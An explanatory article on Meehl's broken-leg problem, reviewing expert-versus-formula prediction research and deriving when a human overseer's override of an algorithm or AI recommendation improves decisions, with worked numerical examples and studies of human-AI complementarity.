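# When humans know something an AI does not: how to admit private information without allowing arbitrary overrides

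## What is a broken-leg case?

A broken-leg case occurs when a person knows a rare fact that an algorithm does not use and that plainly reverses its prediction. An algorithm here is any fixed rule, from a points table to a trained model, that turns recorded inputs into a prediction or recommendation. The term comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared two ways of forecasting what people will do: clinical prediction, in which a person combines the evidence by judgment, whether in a hospital, a bank or a parole office, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. Meehl published a book on the comparison in 1954. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, concluded that nobody had significantly improved on his analysis since.

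The best-known version of the example is in Meehl's 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* An equation gives a probability of .90 that Professor X will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor reports that Professor X has just broken a leg. Everyone drops the prediction at once, even though the equation doesn't include broken legs and nobody has studied how they affect moviegoing. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells the story with a probability of .84 and a hip cast.

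### Why the formula lacks the fact

The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have turned up in the 750 cases used to fit it. If one person in 2,000 has a freshly broken leg on a given evening, a sample of 750 people would include no such person about two times in three. Even if it did include one, a statistician could hardly estimate a weight from a single case. Leaving broken legs out barely reduces the equation's average accuracy.

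Grove and Meehl hold that such facts matter even though they are rare. A wrong guess still harms the patient or applicant, however unusual the circumstance behind it. There are also many kinds of rare facts, and together they can affect a fair share of cases. If a hundred different facts each occur once in 2,000 cases and seldom coincide, about one case in twenty contains one of them.

The statistician cannot simply add them all, either. Grove and Meehl give the example of estimating the probability that Meehl himself, then 75, would die within the following year. An actuary would start from his age, sex and race. A damaged heart valve raises the probability somewhat, a daily five-mile walk and a normal weight lower it, and an enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for the group of people it describes. But every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number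 of groups, so ten such facts give 1,024 groups, many of which will have too few people for a stable frequency. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote more broadly in 1989 that the range of possible intervening events is infinite, in a passage that the philosophers Bishop and Trout quote in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*.

The equation's probability for Professor X was correct given the information it used, because nine in ten people with his recorded characteristics go to the movies on such a night. The doctor's report places him in a much smaller group, people with those characteristics and a broken leg, who have a probability close to zero of going.

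### What makes the broken leg trustworthy

Meehl gave four reasons for believing the doctor over the equation. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect, since people with newly broken legs hardly ever go to the movies. The link also holds across all the other categories in the equation, such as age and fondness for film. Finally, the inference relies only on common knowledge about bodies, not on any doubtful theory.

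The requirement that the link hold across categories is the least obvious of the four. Rain, for example, may keep some people at home but send others to the cinema who would otherwise have gone for a walk. Knowing that it is raining therefore helps only someone who also knows which kind of person Professor X is. That requires a second judgment, which could also be wrong.

Meehl contrasted the broken leg with the case of a patient called Jones. A formula gives a probability of .75 for what Jones will do, and a clinician wants to predict the opposite based on a theory about Jones and mother-figures. All four supports are weak here. The clinician infers the attitude to mother-figures from what Jones has said and done, whereas a doctor can inspect a leg directly. How strongly the attitude governs this behaviour is uncertain, and the effect may well depend on Jones's age, illness or circumstances.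 The inference also relies on a psychological theory that other competent clinicians dispute. Grove and Meehl find the same weakness in most exceptions that parole boards, therapists and admissions committees make, because they seldom know either the special fact or its connection with the outcome with much accuracy.

The clinician could still be partly right about Jones. Suppose the theory is sound enough to lower the probability from .75 to .60. The clinician has learned something real, but the formula's prediction is still the better bet. A consideration like this is a false cue, which a person mistakes for a broken-leg cue even though it changes the odds too little to justify departing from the formula. The consideration itself is often true.

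When a person's judgment and a formula disagree, Meehl advised following the judgment if the situation is "as clear as a broken leg" and otherwise "very, very seldom". He based this severe rule partly on the evidence, having already reviewed about twenty studies in which formulas did at least as well as experts.

Bishop and Trout define the problem more widely, as arising whenever someone has a method that has proved reliable on one class of cases and meets a case that seems, rightly or wrongly, to lie outside that class. This covers doubts about whole populations as well as odd facts about individuals. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item points scale for predicting violent reoffending, came mainly from research on violent psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution. A psychologist assessing prisoners in India might reasonably wonder whether it applies there. Bishop and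 Trout reply that the psychologist's unaided judgment is just as untested in the new setting. The choice between the two should depend on which would do better there, and a feeling of confidence is poor evidence of that.

Bishop and Trout allow that an expert with a well-confirmed theory of why a prediction rule works, as physicians sometimes have, can improve on the rule by selectively departing from it. This is compatible with Meehl's requirement, which excludes doubtful theory, not all theory. But they also report that when experimenters allow people to depart from a formula, people typically identify more broken-leg cases than there are.

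### Overrides and the people who make them

In Meehl's story, the doctor's report only has to make everyone stop believing the equation. In an organisation, someone also needs the power to act on such a report. The overseer is the person entitled to change or stop what an algorithm or AI system decides. An override is a decision by the overseer that replaces the algorithm's recommendation in a particular case. Private information is a fact with predictive value that the overseer has and the algorithm does not use, though it may be widely known. The override channel is the procedure by which the overseer's view can change a decision, together with its conditions, records and limits.

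An everyday case is a driver whose navigation app recommends a route over a bridge. A neighbour has just told the driver that the police closed the bridge ten minutes ago, so the driver takes the tunnel. The driver is the overseer, the closure is the private information, and taking the tunnel is the override. The channel is the steering wheel, which imposes no conditions and doesn't record the reason.

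Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, to delete old files from its servers. Before each deletion, the agent sends an engineer a permission prompt, a request to approve that one action. One prompt concerns a folder of five-year-old emails that nobody has opened since. The engineer refuses because the company's lawyer told her that morning that a pending court case obliges the company to keep them. The prompt gives the engineer fewer options than a steering wheel gives a driver, since she can only approve or refuse. The log records her answer but not her reason.

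In both examples somebody has to choose, and the fact that human judgment and algorithms can complement each other does not settle which to follow. Grove and Meehl consider a dental school applicant who will do well, an equation predicts, but whom the dean's committee expects to do poorly. The school may learn from both methods over the years, but it cannot both admit and reject this applicant.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) formalizes this arrangement using the example of a manager who hires workers. The algorithm uses a rule f to turn each applicant's recorded characteristics X into a recommendation R = f(X). The manager sees R but does not see X directly. The manager may also observe private information U, which the algorithm can never observe directly, before making a decision D. D can depend on R, on U and on the manager's own preferences,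 which the algorithm's designer does not know and may not share. In this notation, a broken leg is a value of U so informative that it should determine D regardless of R.

### Fact, objective or noise

An overseer may override the algorithm for two different reasons, which correspond to U and the preferences. The overseer may have a fact that the algorithm lacks, like the driver who knows about the bridge, or may have a different objective. Suppose the hiring algorithm ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay in the job. A manager who cares more about sales, or who wants to give the job to a cousin, may pass over the top-ranked applicant without disputing the prediction. Better data about the applicant would not resolve either disagreement. Overriding the algorithm to pursue a different objective can be an abuse of the manager's position, or it can correct a designer who chose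 the wrong target for the algorithm.

An override can also be noise, which here means any departure from the algorithm that neither reflects a new fact nor serves a particular aim. Unlike the manager in the model, real overseers often see much of what the algorithm uses, and they can disagree with it just by handling the same inputs worse. Grove and Meehl say that clinicians weight the facts less well than the formula does and apply their own weights inconsistently, so the same file might get different answers on different days. Only the inconsistency is strictly random, since a poor weight produces a steady error. Grove and Meehl thought in 1996 that, as far as anyone knew, these failings might account for most disagreements between clinicians and formulas, with no special fact involved.

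If so, the records could contain good overrides without their showing up in the totals. Take 100 yes-or-no predictions on which a clinician and a formula disagree, with invented numbers. In ten of them, the clinician has noticed a real broken leg and is right nine times. In the other ninety, the clinician has only weighed the file badly and is right thirty times. Overall, the clinician is right 39 times and the formula 61, so the formula does better in total. But banning only the broken-leg exceptions would lower the clinician's score to 31, because it would remove nine correct predictions, add one, and leave the other ninety predictions unchanged. Grove and Meehl saw this possibility. They suggested that, if research supported it, clinicians should be taught to trust the equation in general and to set a high threshold for clear-cut exceptions. They knew of no study that had examined the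 question.

Overrides are hard to sort because those made for different reasons can look identical in the engineer's log. Suppose three engineers each refuse the same deletion. The first knows about the court case. The second is on a team whose bonus depends on never losing data, and refuses nearly every deletion. The third is on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon and would have approved this deletion in the morning.

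The outcome of a single case will not distinguish them either. Professor X stays home one night in ten even with two sound legs, so a person who overrides the equation on a whim will sometimes be right. Asking the overseer for a reason helps somewhat, especially when the reason is a fact others can check. But an overseer who has been misled by a false cue will report it sincerely, as the clinician does with Jones.

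Researchers who study records of past decisions face the same problem. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) explains that mistakes by doctors, judges and managers are hard to detect because researchers don't know these people's preferences or what information they had. A choice that looks like a mistake may be a sensible response to a fact missing from the data, or it may serve another goal. In the version published in 2024, Rambachan derives a statistical test for systematic mistakes that depends on explicit assumptions about how the decisions came about.

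Patterns across many decisions are more informative than single cases. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who appeared to hire against a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, and inferred that these exceptions often reflected bias or error, not only superior knowledge. Meehl wanted clinicians to record how confident they were so that someone could check this against the results. Both approaches need a set of past cases with known outcomes. But the engineer's refusal takes effect today, and whoever designs the channel has to decide how much power to give such a refusal without being able to tell from outside whether it reflects a fact, a different objective or noise.

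## How do experts compare with formulas, and does extra information help them?

You can rarely tell from one override whether the overseer knew something the AI did not, but researchers can compare experts with rules over many past cases. An expert forecasts each case by judgment, a rule forecasts the same cases, and the researcher scores both against the known outcomes. A rule can score well simply because it was fitted to those same cases, so careful researchers test it on new ones or fix its weights in advance.

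The earliest such comparison known to Grove and Meehl is a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, but they left a sizeable share of prisoners undecided, while Burgess's count covered everyone. A forecaster who can skip doubtful cases tends to look better on the rest, so later reviewers excluded studies that gave only the experts this option.

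### What the reviews found

In his 1957 article containing the broken-leg example, Meehl counted 27 comparisons between experts and formulas. Grove and four colleagues later gathered 136 studies and published the full analysis in 2000. They included English-language studies from the 1920s onwards that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical forecast. They excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people or each had data the other lacked. They counted one method as better only if its lead was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%.

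Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies in 2006 and found statistical methods 13% more accurate than experts in their strictest sample. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) breaks down the results for 48 predictions from that review.

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl (1957) | 27 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
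| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Experts seldom beat formulas, but they often tie with them. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. A tie is harder to interpret when deciding whether to allow overrides, because an expert and a formula that are each right 70% of the time may be wrong about the same people or about different ones. Either could correct the other only if they are wrong about different people.

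Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra data that the clinicians had. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well clinicians did against the rule.

In hiring, formulas can predict much better than people do. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of employees and students. For job performance, the correlation between forecast and outcome was more than 50% higher when a formula combined the data than when people did. Some of those people were experts who knew the job and the organisation well.

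### When the expert knows more

The studies most relevant to overrides are those in which the expert knew more than the formula. In most of Grove's 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's data plus other information, and the formula never had more information than the clinicians.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains how to interpret comparisons in which the expert has more information than the formula. If the expert still loses, the result is clear, because the expert had the advantage. If the expert wins, it is unclear whether the reason was better judgment or the extra information, which might have helped a formula just as much.

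In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors had more information than the equation they were compared with. Both predicted the grades of new students. The equation used an aptitude test and the high school record. The counsellors saw both of these, along with other test scores, notes from an earlier interview and an eight-page form covering such things as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

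Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania did worse still. Carroll and colleagues followed up prisoners whom the state's parole board had released in the late 1970s. Interviewers had met each prisoner, read the file and rated the risk, and the board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Yet the interviewers' ratings hardly predicted who would fail on parole within a year, with a highest correlation of .06. Three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) gave a correlation of .22, which is weak but clearly better. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious any new crimes would be, with a correlation of .27, but a yes-or-no record of past heroin use reached .45.

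Dawes tested whether extra information about low-scoring applicants would change the decisions of the committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He had found that a minimum score based on grades and tests would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above that minimum, but he secretly included anyone below it who seemed to have a strength that the scores missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough for a chance of admission. Their strengths were real but were false cues, because for each of these applicants there was someone above the minimum with a comparable strength. The test measured only what the committee would have decided, not how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

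The best examples of experts outperforming formulas come from medicine. Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter found that a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted better than APACHE-II, an intensive-care scoring system. In a study by Sutton, doctors who saw the patients made better diagnoses than a formula did. Dawes and colleagues think the doctors may have noticed valid signs at the bedside that the formulas did not include. They also report that a later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors' judgment did. An expert's advantage may therefore last only until someone adds the missing signs to the formula, which is possible for common signs but not for every rare fact.

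Yaniv and Hogarth argued in *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993) that whether people or models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it.

Extra information can also fail to improve predictions, or make them worse. Collins's *Additional information* describes a prediction task in which people were right 17% of the time. Receiving all 40 available variables left their accuracy unchanged but raised their confidence from 24% to over 30%. Oskamp found in 1965 that psychologists making a clinical diagnosis soon stopped becoming more accurate as they read more, while their confidence kept growing. In a 2007 study by Hall and colleagues, people predicted basketball results less accurately when they learned the teams' names as well as the performance statistics.

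In other cases, experts gathered useful information but made little use of it in their overall judgments. Einhorn asked pathologists to rate biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable, on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings were barely related to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

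Wittman had found much the same in 1941 with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were impressions that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, and the weights were also set by judgment. Even so, the scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

### Why a consistent rule does better

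Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' losses with the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A researcher first fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the recorded facts, or cues. The researcher then fits a second formula that predicts the expert's forecasts from the same cues, and so obtains a model of the expert. Four correlations describe how the two relate:

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the first formula's predictions. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
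- Rs is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the model of the expert. It measures consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how good the expert's typical weights are.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the expert's forecasts that the formulas leave unexplained. It measures any insight beyond the formulas.

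In the standard lens equation, the expert's accuracy r, meaning the correlation between forecast and outcome, is

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula's accuracy (Re) is .50. The expert has nearly ideal weights (G = .90), applies them unevenly (Rs = .70) and has no further insight (C = 0). The expert's accuracy is then .90 × .50 × .70, or about .32. If the expert applied the same weights every time, Rs would be 1 and accuracy would rise to .45. An expert who remained inconsistent would need a C of about .30 to match the formula.

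Real experts seldom have that much. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is usually zero or very small, and that a model of an expert consistently predicts better than the expert. So when experts depart from their usual weights, they are mostly making errors, even when the departure feels like insight into the particular case.

However, a low C does not prove that experts lack private information. Dawes and colleagues say these analyses apply to judgments made from facts that a researcher can code. The analyses are good evidence that people find little in a file that a simple formula would miss, but weaker evidence about facts outside the file.

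Formulas also predict better when chance plays a part. Much of what decides how a life goes happens after the forecast, such as which old friends a parolee meets in the first days out of prison. Statisticians use regression to find the weights that predict best despite such chance events. The exact weights often matter little, provided each fact counts in the right direction. Many predictors overlap, as grades and test scores do, so moderate changes in their weights barely alter how people rank.

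People are more inclined than formulas to read meaning into noise. Camerer, in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, compares human judgment to a machine-learning model that overfits, meaning it learns accidental features of past cases as though they were general patterns. Engineers add a penalty for complexity to prevent this, but human judgment has no natural equivalent. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, an earlier chapter by Camerer and Johnson says that experts tend to use configural rules, in which the meaning of one fact depends on another, and that these rules often predict badly. Formulas also gain little from such combinations. Grove and Meehl found that, excluding one very large study, the lead over clinicians was only about two percentage points larger for configural formulas than for simpler ones.

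Experts also seldom learn how their forecasts turned out. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check on their clients years later, or keep written forecasts so that they can't wrongly believe afterward that they had predicted the outcome. A statistician can routinely use outcomes to update a formula. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a related consensus, which they date to the 1990s, that people become expert at decisions only under particular conditions.

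### Objections to the comparisons

Many practitioners reject these findings. Some argue that researchers have no agreed list of all the predictions worth studying, so they may have picked tasks or experts that made judgment look bad. Dawes and colleagues reply that settings more favorable to experts could exist, but researchers have looked for them and found none. Grove and Meehl also found that experience and training made little difference, which weakens the complaint that the studies used poor experts.

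Critics have also found faults in individual studies. In one, staff on a psychiatric ward predicted which patients would become violent. If they then took precautions that worked, their correct warnings would have counted as mistakes. In Pennsylvania, the interviewers may have kept the most dangerous prisoners inside, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved on parole. Dawes and colleagues reply that criticising studies one by one requires a new and untested explanation for each, although the results all point the same way. That is a good defence of the general finding, but not of the exact Pennsylvania figures, because the board refused parole in about 15% of cases and the follow-up contains no evidence on whether those refusals were right.

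A statistician can update a formula as new results come in, so Dawes and colleagues call it a simple error to object that formulas are too rigid for a changing world. Recht is less confident that anyone will update them. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

Recht also stresses how narrow the contest is. Meehl compared experts and formulas only on questions with a short list of possible answers and with data that a formula could use. For open-ended questions he considered clinicians indispensable. Within those limits, Recht argues, scoring by averages makes the formula the winner almost by definition. Take everyone who has the same recorded data, and let q be the share of them for whom the outcome occurs. Suppose the score is the squared difference between the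 forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. The group's average score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Even someone who knew every outcome in advance could improve on the group's own rate only by treating people with identical data differently. If the future resembles the past, counting past cases comes close to that optimum.

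The argument assumes that both sides have the same data. A doctor who knows about a broken leg has more, and can in principle beat the formula, but this knowledge barely changes the average score. Suppose the formula gives a probability of .90 and one person in 2,000 has a broken leg that makes the outcome impossible. Catching every such case reduces the average squared error by .90² ÷ 2,000, or about .0004. If the doctor's other forecasts are too high or too low by five percentage points, that adds .05², or .0025, about six times as much. A doctor who reliably spots broken legs can therefore still score worse than the formula by being slightly inconsistent about everyone else.

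An overseer could avoid that loss by accepting the formula's forecast except when there is a broken leg. Most of the studies in the reviews didn't test this arrangement, since the experts made their own forecasts for every case. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen came closer in 1986, when they asked people to pick the winners of past baseball awards and gave them the rule of choosing the player whose team finished higher, which was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball were more likely to remember the actual winner, but they did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups did worse than the rule alone would have. Goldberg got a similar result in 1968 with experts who had a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis.

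Both results fit Bishop and Trout's remark that people see more broken legs (exceptions that justify overriding a formula) than there are. But Dawes and colleagues caution that researchers had tried showing people the formula's answer before they decided in only a few settings.

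## When does an override make a decision better?

An overseer who too often treats cases as exceptions can still do more good than harm, depending on how often the overrides are right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The condition for one decision

When a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan, an override corrects the decision if the algorithm was wrong and spoils it if the algorithm was right. Let q be the probability that the algorithm is wrong, given its recommendation and the new fact. The override changes the chance of a right decision from 1 − q to q. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it therefore helps on average only when q is greater than one half.

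A fact can make the algorithm much less reliable without meeting this condition. A fact's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the fact is when the algorithm's prediction is false than when it is true. A prediction with a probability of .90 has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, so only a fact with a likelihood ratio above 9 should reverse it. At a probability of .99, the ratio must be above 99. For Meehl's patient Jones, a theory that lowers the probability from .75 to .60 has a ratio of 2, but reversing the prediction would take a ratio above 3.

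When the two errors differ in cost, the better choice is the one with the lowest expected cost given the evidence, as Elkan (2001) puts it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that a patient has cancer, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of an unnecessary biopsy. The biopsy is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

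p > F / (F + M)

*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If an algorithm recommends no biopsy, his doctor should override it if a new fact raises the risk to 20% or more, even if he probably still doesn't have cancer. If the algorithm recommends a biopsy, the doctor should override it only if a new fact brings the risk below 20%.

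An algorithm that recommends biopsies at 20% already takes these harms into account. A doctor who overrides it at 10% to be on the safe side is pursuing a different objective rather than adding a fact.

### A worked example

In practice, overseers don't know which of their cues are real. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. An algorithm is right in 90% of cases. Real broken-leg cues occur in 2% of cases, and there the algorithm is right only 5% of the time. In the other 98% it must then be right about 91.7% of the time. The overseer spots 80% of the real cues, but also sees false cues in 5% of the other cases, and overrides the algorithm every time. In 100,000 cases, this gives:

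| What the overseer sees | Cases | Right if the algorithm decides | Right with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real cue | 1,600 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Nothing, but there is a real cue | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| A false cue | 4,900 | 4,495 | 405 |
| Nothing, correctly | 93,100 | 85,405 | 85,405 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90,000 | 87,350 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to about 87.4%. The overseer is good at spotting broken legs and mistakes only one ordinary case in twenty for one, but ordinary cases outnumber broken legs 49 to 1. About 30% of the 6,500 overrides are right.

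To find the break-even rate, note that overriding on a real cue raises the chance of a right decision by .95 − .05, or .90. Overriding on a false cue lowers it by about .917 − .083, or .835. If f is the rate of false cues among ordinary cases, the gains and losses balance when

.02 × .80 × .90 = f × .98 × .835

This gives a limit of f ≈ 1.8%, which means the overseer can see a false cue in at most about one in 57 ordinary cases. Even if the overseer spotted every real cue, the limit would rise only to 2.2%.

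More generally, let a be the algorithm's overall accuracy, k the share of cases with real cues, r the algorithm's accuracy in those cases and s the share of real cues that the overseer spots. The break-even rate is then

f = s × k × (1 − 2r) / [2a − 1 + k × (1 − 2r)]

With s and r as before, the rate changes as follows:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Real cues in 2% of cases | In 1% | In 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
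| 80% | 2.33% | 1.18% | 0.60% |
| 90% | 1.76% | 0.89% | 0.45% |
| 95% | 1.57% | 0.79% | 0.40% |

Halving the number of real cues roughly halves the rate of false cues the overseer can tolerate. A better algorithm also lowers this tolerable rate, but by less.

The overseer's task could be easier than in the example, which spreads false cues evenly over ordinary cases. An overseer might instead doubt the algorithm mainly where it is weak. If all the false cues occurred in cases where the algorithm is right 70% of the time, each would do less than half as much damage, and the break-even rate would be about 3.7%.

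The other factor is the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose that one error is four times as bad as the other and that the percentages in the example stay the same. The break-even rate rises to about 10% if every override guards against the worse error, as when a doctor orders a biopsy that the algorithm advised against, but falls to about 0.3% if every override risks the worse error. An overseer who sees false cues in 5% of ordinary cases would therefore do good in the first job and harm in the second.

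### When the two together beat either alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition. Let X be the truth, H the person's own judgment, A the AI's judgment and F the final decision. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows them whenever they agree. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if

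Pr(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > 1/2

For the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone, more than half of the person's overrides must correct an error by the AI. The pair's decisions differ from the AI's only when the person overrides it, so the pair's gain in correct decisions is the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones. If the person is more accurate than the AI, the pair must instead beat the person alone, so more than half of the person's switches to the AI's answer must be right.

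Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their original diagnosis against the AI's answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
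| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides made the results worse than the AI's own. Clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone only in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were already at least slightly better than the AI.

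Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI may discourage people from correcting it. A simpler explanation also fits the counts. A more accurate AI is right in more of the disagreements, so overrides fail more often even if people behave as before. Still, the clinicians could tell to some extent when to insist. With the heart traces, they were right in 32% of all disagreements and in 41% of those where they kept their own answer, which is still less than half.

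The average errors of the person and the AI are not enough to predict how well they will do together. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into types and assume that the pair's error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. They prove that the pair's average error cannot be lower than both the person's and the AI's if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person's view always gets the same weight.

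Donahue and colleagues give the example of a doctor who misjudges the severity of a disease by 0.75 grades on average, with an algorithm that is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the doctor's view gets a weight of 25% on the first and 75% on the second. If the doctor's errors are 1 on the first type and 0.5 on the second, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the joint error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the doctor's errors are instead 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, their averages are unchanged but the joint error falls to 0.45. It falls because the two now differ more in which patients they judge well, so it helps more to give each one more weight where it is better. Even then, the joint error on the second type is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone. They show that whenever the pair has a lower average error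 than either member, its error on some type of case must be higher than one member's would be alone.

### When both rely on the same evidence

To apply the condition, an overseer has to estimate how likely the algorithm is to be wrong when the two disagree. The overseer's own confidence is a poor guide to this, even when it is well founded. Suppose an overseer is 95% sure in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. The algorithm agrees with the overseer in 940 cases, all of them correct, and disagrees in 60. All 50 of the overseer's mistakes are among those 60 disagreements, so the overseer is right in only 10 of the cases where an override is possible.

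Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining two such forecasts avoids this problem. They assume that both forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate forecaster alone. The only safe rules always follow the same forecaster, except when the other is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one side decide and the other correct only obvious errors. A freshly broken leg is about as certain as everyday evidence gets, so Meehl's severe rule nearly fits the exception for complete certainty.

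Agreement between a human and an AI can also mislead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83% if they come from independent evidence. But if both flags come from the same reading of the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who overlooks this counts the same evidence twice.

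Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

benefit of assistance = information the AI adds − loss from misusing it

The effect of an AI's advice on a person's decisions can be split into two parts. The first is how much the advice would help an ideal decision-maker beyond what the person already knows. The second is the gap between that ideal and what the person does. One form of misuse is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's view as independent of their own. This analysis is based on earlier experiments with people who had overlapping sources.

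The size of the loss depends on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Suppose an overseer knows ten equally informative facts, and the AI summarises five, of which the overseer already knows four. The overlap is 80%. If the overseer's starting belief is as informative as the ten facts together, the formulas give an expected squared error of .500 without the AI. Ideal use of the AI's advice would lower this by .007, to .493. An overseer who treats the advice as independent counts the shared facts twice and gets .528, a loss of .035 compared with ideal use.

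In this model, even a weak AI helps a person who neglects correlation as long as the overlap is below one half. Above that, the AI has to be strong enough to make up for the double counting. If the overlap is very high, the assisted person never does better than both the AI alone and the person alone, no matter how capable the AI is.

A true and relevant fact that the algorithm never received may justify only a small change to its prediction, because other data may already reflect most of the fact's predictive value. Say that an algorithm puts a borrower's risk of default at 30%, partly because of missed payments, and a loan officer knows that the borrower has lost a job. Among borrowers in general, losing a job might multiply the odds of default by 4, which would raise the risk to 63%. But among borrowers who have already missed payments, it might multiply the odds by only 1.2, because missed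 payments often result from losing a job. The risk would then be 34%.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how a person can use an AI's forecasts without knowing how accurate the AI is. A cautious way of using them is guaranteed to help on average if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to coincide with the person's. If their errors do tend to coincide, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the person's own information poor enough, to compensate. When Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models, the errors did tend to coincide. Telling the models to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

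These results are less discouraging for an organisation that records the human's judgment, the AI's judgment and the outcome. Byun and Wilder show that someone who knows how the two sets of forecasts relate to each other and to the truth can benefit from any information in the AI's forecasts that their own lack. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method for estimating the correlation between human and machine judgments from data.

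### What changes when the AI gets more context

Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay about the same when an AI gets better at using the same sources, but it can change when developers give the AI new kinds of sources. If the new sources contain facts the overseer already has, the overlap increases and the overseer has less private information. Facts that nobody involved had before make the AI more accurate without reducing the overseer's private information. Both kinds of facts raise the standard an override has to meet.

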